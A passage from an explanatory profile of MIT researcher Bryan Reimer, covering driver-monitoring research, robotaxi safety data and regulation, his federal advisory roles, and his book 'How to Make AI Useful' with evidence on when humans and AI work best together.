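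Drivers learned to respond to alerts faster, so fewer alerts escalated in the second half of the month. But drivers also spent more time looking away and doing other things, and set off more first reminders. There were 16 lockouts in all. Drivers had worked out how long they could ignore the road before the car alerted them. Mueller and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because drivers who adapt to weak safeguards should adapt to strong ones too. Fourteen drivers are too few to tell how common each habit is, and the study did not test whether a stricter system prevents crashes.

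On present evidence, Reimer's worry about attention is well founded, but his implied conclusion that FSD is too risky to use is unproven. To settle the question, researchers would need video of both the driver and the road from a random sample of owners of current cars, including people in their eighties. They would have to record rare failures as well as planned takeovers, and count hazards that drivers never noticed. AVT has the right cameras but in too few cars. Tesla, which has enough, could let independent researchers examine what drivers were doing before each serious failure.

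### Better assistance or driverless service

Robotaxi operators respond that if people are poor supervisors, they shouldn't be asked to supervise. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has the largest service in the United States. Governing, a magazine on state and local government, put its fleet at 2,000 vehicles in and around Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, with plans for nearly 20 more places, so the fleet has probably grown since. Tesla also runs robotaxis. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, put that fleet at about 1,000 in October 2026, as Lambert reported in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

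Waymo's safety figures are the best argument for going driverless. Fung, Kilander and Shannon (2026), in *Building Trust Through Transparency*, cited its October 2025 report of 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and no deaths. The absence of deaths is weak evidence. The US has only a little over one road death per 100 million miles, and the whole industry had logged 145 million driverless miles by May 2025, according to its trade association. Serious injuries are more common, and a 91 per cent reduction is too large to explain by chance alone.

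However, critics doubt these figures because Waymo produced them itself. The writers of a Streetsblog NYC opinion article (2026) pointed out that a study favourable to Waymo had ten authors, all of them Waymo employees. They also contrasted Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Tesla was ten times safer than Waymo with reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin did four times worse than human drivers. The two claims about Tesla may describe different things, since a supervised Tesla has a driver to prevent crashes and a robotaxi does not. Despite the doubts about Waymo's data, Fung and colleagues called it one of the most extensive public views of driverless safety. Reimer's complaint that nobody can check the numbers applies more strongly to Tesla.

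Crash rates also leave out some of the harm, such as a death that a car might cause by blocking a fire engine without hitting anyone. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers that it had "identified a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Some had failed to yield to emergency crews or to react to fire and smoke.

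Reimer told NBC that month that these were more than rare exceptions and amounted to an "operational readiness problem", as Wu reported in *Bryan Reimer Appears Live on NBC, Reacts to NHTSA Call to Action*. He proposes a conditional permit that would initially limit an operator to certain streets or hours, for example. Regulators would then widen or narrow those limits according to safety data from the road. He thinks this would build public trust before an accident destroyed it. In a 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, cited by Governing, only 13 per cent of American drivers said they trusted driverless vehicles, and six in ten were afraid to ride in one.

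Reason's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways. Is That Really Safer?* argues that regulators consider the risks of driverless cars but overlook the risks of delaying them. If Waymo's figures are even roughly right, each trip that a restriction shifts to a human driver becomes more dangerous. A conditional permit could meet this objection if regulators loosened the conditions as readily as they tightened them. Governments are currently loosening some controls and tightening others. The federal government is rewriting standards to allow cars without steering wheels while pressing Waymo about emergency crews, Axios' *Future of Mobility* reported. California has given its regulator new enforcement tools and a larger role in collecting data, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

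Reimer's case for driver assistance is stronger on reach than on proven safety. Tesla alone has hundreds of FSD subscribers for every Waymo in Governing's count, and other carmakers sell driver assistance too. A modest improvement in all those cars could prevent more injuries than a large one in a few thousand taxis, even though a taxi covers far more miles in a day. It could also help people whom robotaxis do not serve. Waymo's list did not include Denver, let alone the mountain road where Spalding lives. Snow, which hides lane markings, has slowed expansion into colder places. But neither Reimer nor the carmakers have shown that better monitoring would reduce injuries by close to the amount Waymo reports.

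His doubts about robotaxi economics are harder to assess, because operators do not publish their full costs. CoMotion's *If Robotaxis Get This Cheap, Why Own a Car?* takes the opposite view, forecasting that robotaxis will make a profit at 50 cents a mile within four or five years. The forecast relies heavily on Tesla, which spends about $60,000 on hardware per vehicle, while rivals have spent $100,000 or more. Cheaper vehicles would help, but an operator must also pay for cleaning, charging, insurance, remote staff and the miles its cars drive empty.

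Not everyone shares his preference for cars that people own. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, gives "a qualified yes" to the question of whether robotaxis should end the personal car's dominance. It accepts that some benefits of automation, such as freeing up the driver's time, come with any automated car, whether private or shared. The case for robotaxis must therefore rest on the advantages of sharing vehicles. Reimer's forecast also faces a difficulty, because a robotaxi company can keep its cars to streets it knows and service them every night, whereas a private buyer will expect to go anywhere and may neglect the maintenance.

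Injury rates from an independent body would be the best evidence for choosing between the two approaches. They should cover driverless cars, cars with assistance on and similar cars with it off, on the same roads and in the same weather, and include crashes just after a driver takes over. Regulators would also need to know how many times emergency vehicles were blocked and how many times remote staff had to step in. For the business question, the most useful figure is an operator's total cost per paid mile in a city where it no longer subsidises fares. Reimer's prediction about personal automated cars can't be tested until someone sells one that lets its owner stop watching the road on most journeys, and buyers see the price.

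## Advisory roles, the book on AI and his position in 2026

Reimer's work on drivers led to his appointment to two federal advisory bodies. In 2025 he co-wrote a book that applies what he learned from studying cars to AI in general.

### The transportation committee

The US Department of Transportation set up the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee in December 2023. Its 27 members came from local government, industry, labour unions and universities, according to the department's *DOT Launches New Advisory Committee to Help Shape Federal Approach* (2023). Reimer was appointed in January 2024. Under the department's *Charter for the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee* (2024), the members advised on questions that the transportation secretary put to them, but the department did not have to follow their advice.

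In October 2023, President Biden ordered the U.S. Department of Transportation to seek advice on the safe and responsible use of AI in transport. Reimer became vice chair of the subcommittee that took this on and also joined the subcommittee on innovation for safety, Wu reported in *Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee Delivers Report to U.S. Department of Transportation*. He told Wu that the AI discussions were eye-opening because people with "seemingly polar opposite perspectives" lobbied for their views.

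The full committee adopted its AI chapter in December 2024. Nat Beuse of Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, abstained, and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, voted against it. In the chapter, the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (2024) advised the department to keep an inventory of AI in the transport system, open an office to watch for its risks and give whistleblowers a way to report harm.

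The committee wanted the federal database of fatal crashes to record which driver assistance features a car had and which software version it was running. That would help outsiders check safety claims they now have to take on trust. It also asked the department to fund new data sets, including naturalistic driving data, and to speed up the spread of driver monitoring. Members disliked the word "monitoring" and advised officials to avoid it where it would cause needless fear, but to use it for tools that greatly increase a government's or company's power over an individual.

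Reimer's own contribution is hard to trace. The members said that the chapter did "not fully represent any specific individual's perspective". He joined the adoption meeting late, by video, according to minutes from the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (2024). The minutes record two remarks by him, that the wording on monitoring was a hard-fought compromise and that the recommendations gave the department tangible steps forward.

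The chapter contains ideas that Reimer often expresses. It warns that people lose skills they stop using and grow less alert as automation fails less often, and it recommends using AI to support workers rather than replace them. But these ideas are common among human factors researchers, and the committee cited Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) on excessive trust in automation. The recommendations on driving data and driver monitoring could also benefit the AVT Consortium and suppliers close to Reimer. Both sets of recommendations can be justified on safety grounds, and nothing in the minutes connects him to either.

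Deputy Secretary Polly Trottenberg told members at the December meeting that tight budgets might limit what the department could carry out, and a new administration took office five weeks later. In August 2025 the department dismissed all the members of its federal advisory committees, NOTUS reported. Pawlyk and Acharya (2025), in *Aviation and rail safety advisers dismissed over DEI and climate concerns*, cited a document showing that the dismissals affected 25 committees. Neither article names Reimer's committee. The department promised to appoint new members and said it was not permanently disbanding any committee.

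His committee has most likely lapsed. Its charter ran for two years from 25 July 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Notice to Renew the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (TTAC)* (2024), and the department does not appear to have announced another renewal. MIT CTL describes his service in the past tense. Other committees were also largely idle. The department's 30 active committees held 19 meetings in 2025, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Checking In on USDOT Advisory Committees*, and the transportation secretary created a new advisory board with private-sector members.

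### The aviation task force

MIT (2025) announced in January 2025 that Reimer had joined the Task Force on Human Factors in Aviation Safety, which advises the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Congress ordered the FAA to create the task force and wanted it to include human factors experts from outside aviation. Reimer is one of those experts.

Under its FAA charter, *Task Force on Human Factors in Aviation Safety Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2024), the task force sends the agency written recommendations. It cannot make rules, although the FAA classes it as a "rulemaking committee". Its main job is to identify the human factors that contribute most to aviation risk. It must also judge whether training gives pilots an adequate understanding of automated systems, and review the rules on fatigue.

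The FAA certifies airliners using assumptions about how quickly pilots will respond and how reliably they will perform in a sudden emergency. One of the task force's jobs is to recommend whether to revise those assumptions, a question close to Reimer's research on drivers. Designers of driver assistance face the same problem when they decide how much warning a driver needs before taking over. Pilots have far more training than drivers, but they too can lose skills. In 2013 the FAA warned that constant use of automated flight systems could make pilots worse at recovering an aircraft quickly when something goes wrong.

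The task force's recommendations are not yet public. It meets in private, and an FAA official decides when to release its report. The report is due by mid-January 2027, two years after the first meeting on 15 and 16 January 2025. But the charter was to expire on 24 October 2026 unless the FAA extended it, and the agency does not appear to have announced an extension. The task force may have finished early, received an extension that was not publicized, or lapsed before reporting. The 2025 dismissals may not have affected it, because the FAA set it up under a different law from the one that governs ordinary federal advisory committees.

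### Company and institute roles

Reimer sits on the Research Advisory Board of Autoliv, a Swedish-American maker of airbags, seat belts and steering wheels. He also advises AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, which helps companies and public bodies use the technology. MIT CTL lists both roles as current but does not give starting dates.

Reimer advised Affectiva, a company that grew out of MIT's Media Lab, until the Swedish driver-monitoring company Smart Eye bought it in 2021. Affectiva developed software that infers people's emotions from their faces and voices, and later adapted it to watch drivers and passengers.

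### How to Make AI Useful

Reimer wrote *How to Make AI Useful* with Magnus Lindkvist, a Swedish futurologist. LID Publishing released it in Britain in October 2025 and in the United States a month later. Reimer and Lindkvist ask what AI is useful for, and for whom. They compare it to electricity, the personal computer and the smartphone, which became valuable as people built them into their work and daily lives.

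The book divides AI's development into three stages, according to the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *MIT CTL Scientist and Global Futurologist Launch Book* (2025). In the "Wow!" phase, people marvel at what AI can do. In the "Whoa!" phase, organisations discover its limits and struggle to make it work at scale. In the "Grow!" phase, they refine it and fit it into their work, and it brings real progress. The last stage is not automatic, so the book is partly a forecast and partly advice. Reimer said in an interview with Gramer, in *How an MIT Research Scientist Makes AI Useful*, that the question was what people would let AI change, rather than what AI would change.

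In the same interview he distinguished capability from usefulness, saying that even an extremely capable tool is of no use if nobody uses it. He thought many businesses were rushing to adopt an "AI strategy" without deciding what problem they wanted to solve or what return they expected. His remedy, drawn from his research on drivers, was to watch what people do before designing for them. Drivers often do things they know they shouldn't, and telling them to stop rarely works.

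Reimer's slogan for using AI is "copilot, not autopilot". He writes his own text and then asks ChatGPT to improve the wording or adjust the tone for a particular audience. He also uses it to interpret confusing messages from colleagues. He treats its answers as one more opinion. He trusts his colleagues' opinions more, but they aren't available at 11 at night.

Reimer's example of good design was Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free driver assistance. He told Gramer that GM built it around keeping the driver attentive, whereas Tesla at first left the driver out of its thinking about Autopilot. He said that Super Cruise had far fewer incidents. But he gave no crash rates, and Super Cruise works only on roads that GM has mapped, so the comparison may not be fair. He expected both companies' philosophies to prove wrong in the long run.

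Reversing cameras show the danger of relying too much on assistance. Engineers meant them to add to a driver's view, but many drivers now stare at the screen and no longer turn round. Reimer expects people to rely too much on AI in the same way. Someone who leaves all editing to AI will become a worse editor, he told Gramer, and children may not learn skills in the way their parents did. He wants people to decide which skills they will need and use AI to build those, rather than try to preserve every old skill.

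This is sensible when a skill is no longer needed. It is harder to apply when the person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes. That person helps only if they still pay attention and know enough to step in, and using the copilot can weaken both. A writer who becomes a weaker editor may stop noticing when ChatGPT has changed the meaning of a sentence. In Reimer's own field, drivers look away from the road more once Autopilot is on.

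Some of the praise for Reimer and Lindkvist's *How to Make AI Useful* comes from people with ties to Reimer. The AgeLab's page for the book has endorsements from Joseph Coughlin, the lab's director; Rana el Kaliouby, Affectiva's co-founder; and the chief executive of Aptiv, which belonged to the AVT Consortium under its former name, Delphi.

### Whether AI does better alone

The opposing view is that AI will often do better without a human partner. Once a system is more accurate than the person checking it, many of that person's corrections will replace right answers with wrong ones. Robotaxi companies already make a similar argument for removing the driver.

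Medical diagnosis offers some of the strongest evidence for this view. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study the company published in *Science* on 22 October. Its AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80 per cent of the time and the physicians 47 per cent.

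These figures compare the AI alone with physicians using reference materials, so they do not measure how well a doctor and the AI would do together. They do show how hard it would be for a doctor to improve on the AI. In 100 very hard cases, the AI would get about 83 right and 17 wrong. If a doctor reviewed its answers and corrected five errors, the pair would beat the AI alone only if the doctor changed fewer than five correct answers to wrong ones. A doctor who could solve only 36 of the cases without the AI would often be tempted to overrule a correct diagnosis.

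In an earlier trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave written cases to 50 physicians. Half could use GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. The median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

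Reimer could fairly take this as support for his distinction between capability and usefulness. The doctors gained almost nothing from a very capable tool, and better training or a better design might have helped. But the result fits poorly with his preference for copilots, because GPT-4 did best without a doctor.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, also at MIT, looked beyond medicine in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when people outperformed the AI and to worsen them when the AI outperformed people. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

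The book's claim is therefore stronger for some tasks than others. Cooperation tends to help with tasks like polishing writing, for which Reimer uses ChatGPT, but it may not help with diagnosis. Improvements in AI since those experiments have probably increased the number of tasks it does better alone. Accuracy isn't the only consideration, since patients may want a doctor who can examine them and take responsibility for the decision. But if an AI working alone would make fewer mistakes, insisting on a copilot would lead to more missed diagnoses.

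The transportation committee recommended running AI "shadows" alongside the department's ordinary work, so that officials could compare human decisions with decisions delegated more fully to AI. Adding a group of staff who worked with the AI would also test Reimer and Lindkvist's claim.

### Present post and awards

MIT CTL currently lists Reimer as a Research Scientist / Engineer at the AgeLab. He leads research on human-centred technology, co-directs the AVT and AHEAD consortia, and advises companies and governments. MIT CTL credits him with more than 350 publications.

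Two of his main awards are from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the largest scientific association in his field. In 2019 he received its Jack A. Kraft Innovator Award, which recognises efforts to extend human factors to new areas. MIT News reported that the society gave him the award for founding and managing his three industry consortia. A biography on the FAV Summit website also lists a 2018 Autos 2050 Impact Award and the Detroit Institute of Ophthalmology's 2024 Bartimaeus Award, but gives no reason for either.

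Reimer received the society's 2025 A. R. Lauer Safety Award for his contributions to human factors in safety (MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, 2025). Linda Angell, who nominated him, praised his research but said that he stood out for getting carmakers, suppliers, insurers and policymakers to work together on safety. She has seen this firsthand as president of Touchstone Evaluations, which helped found AHEAD and AVT.
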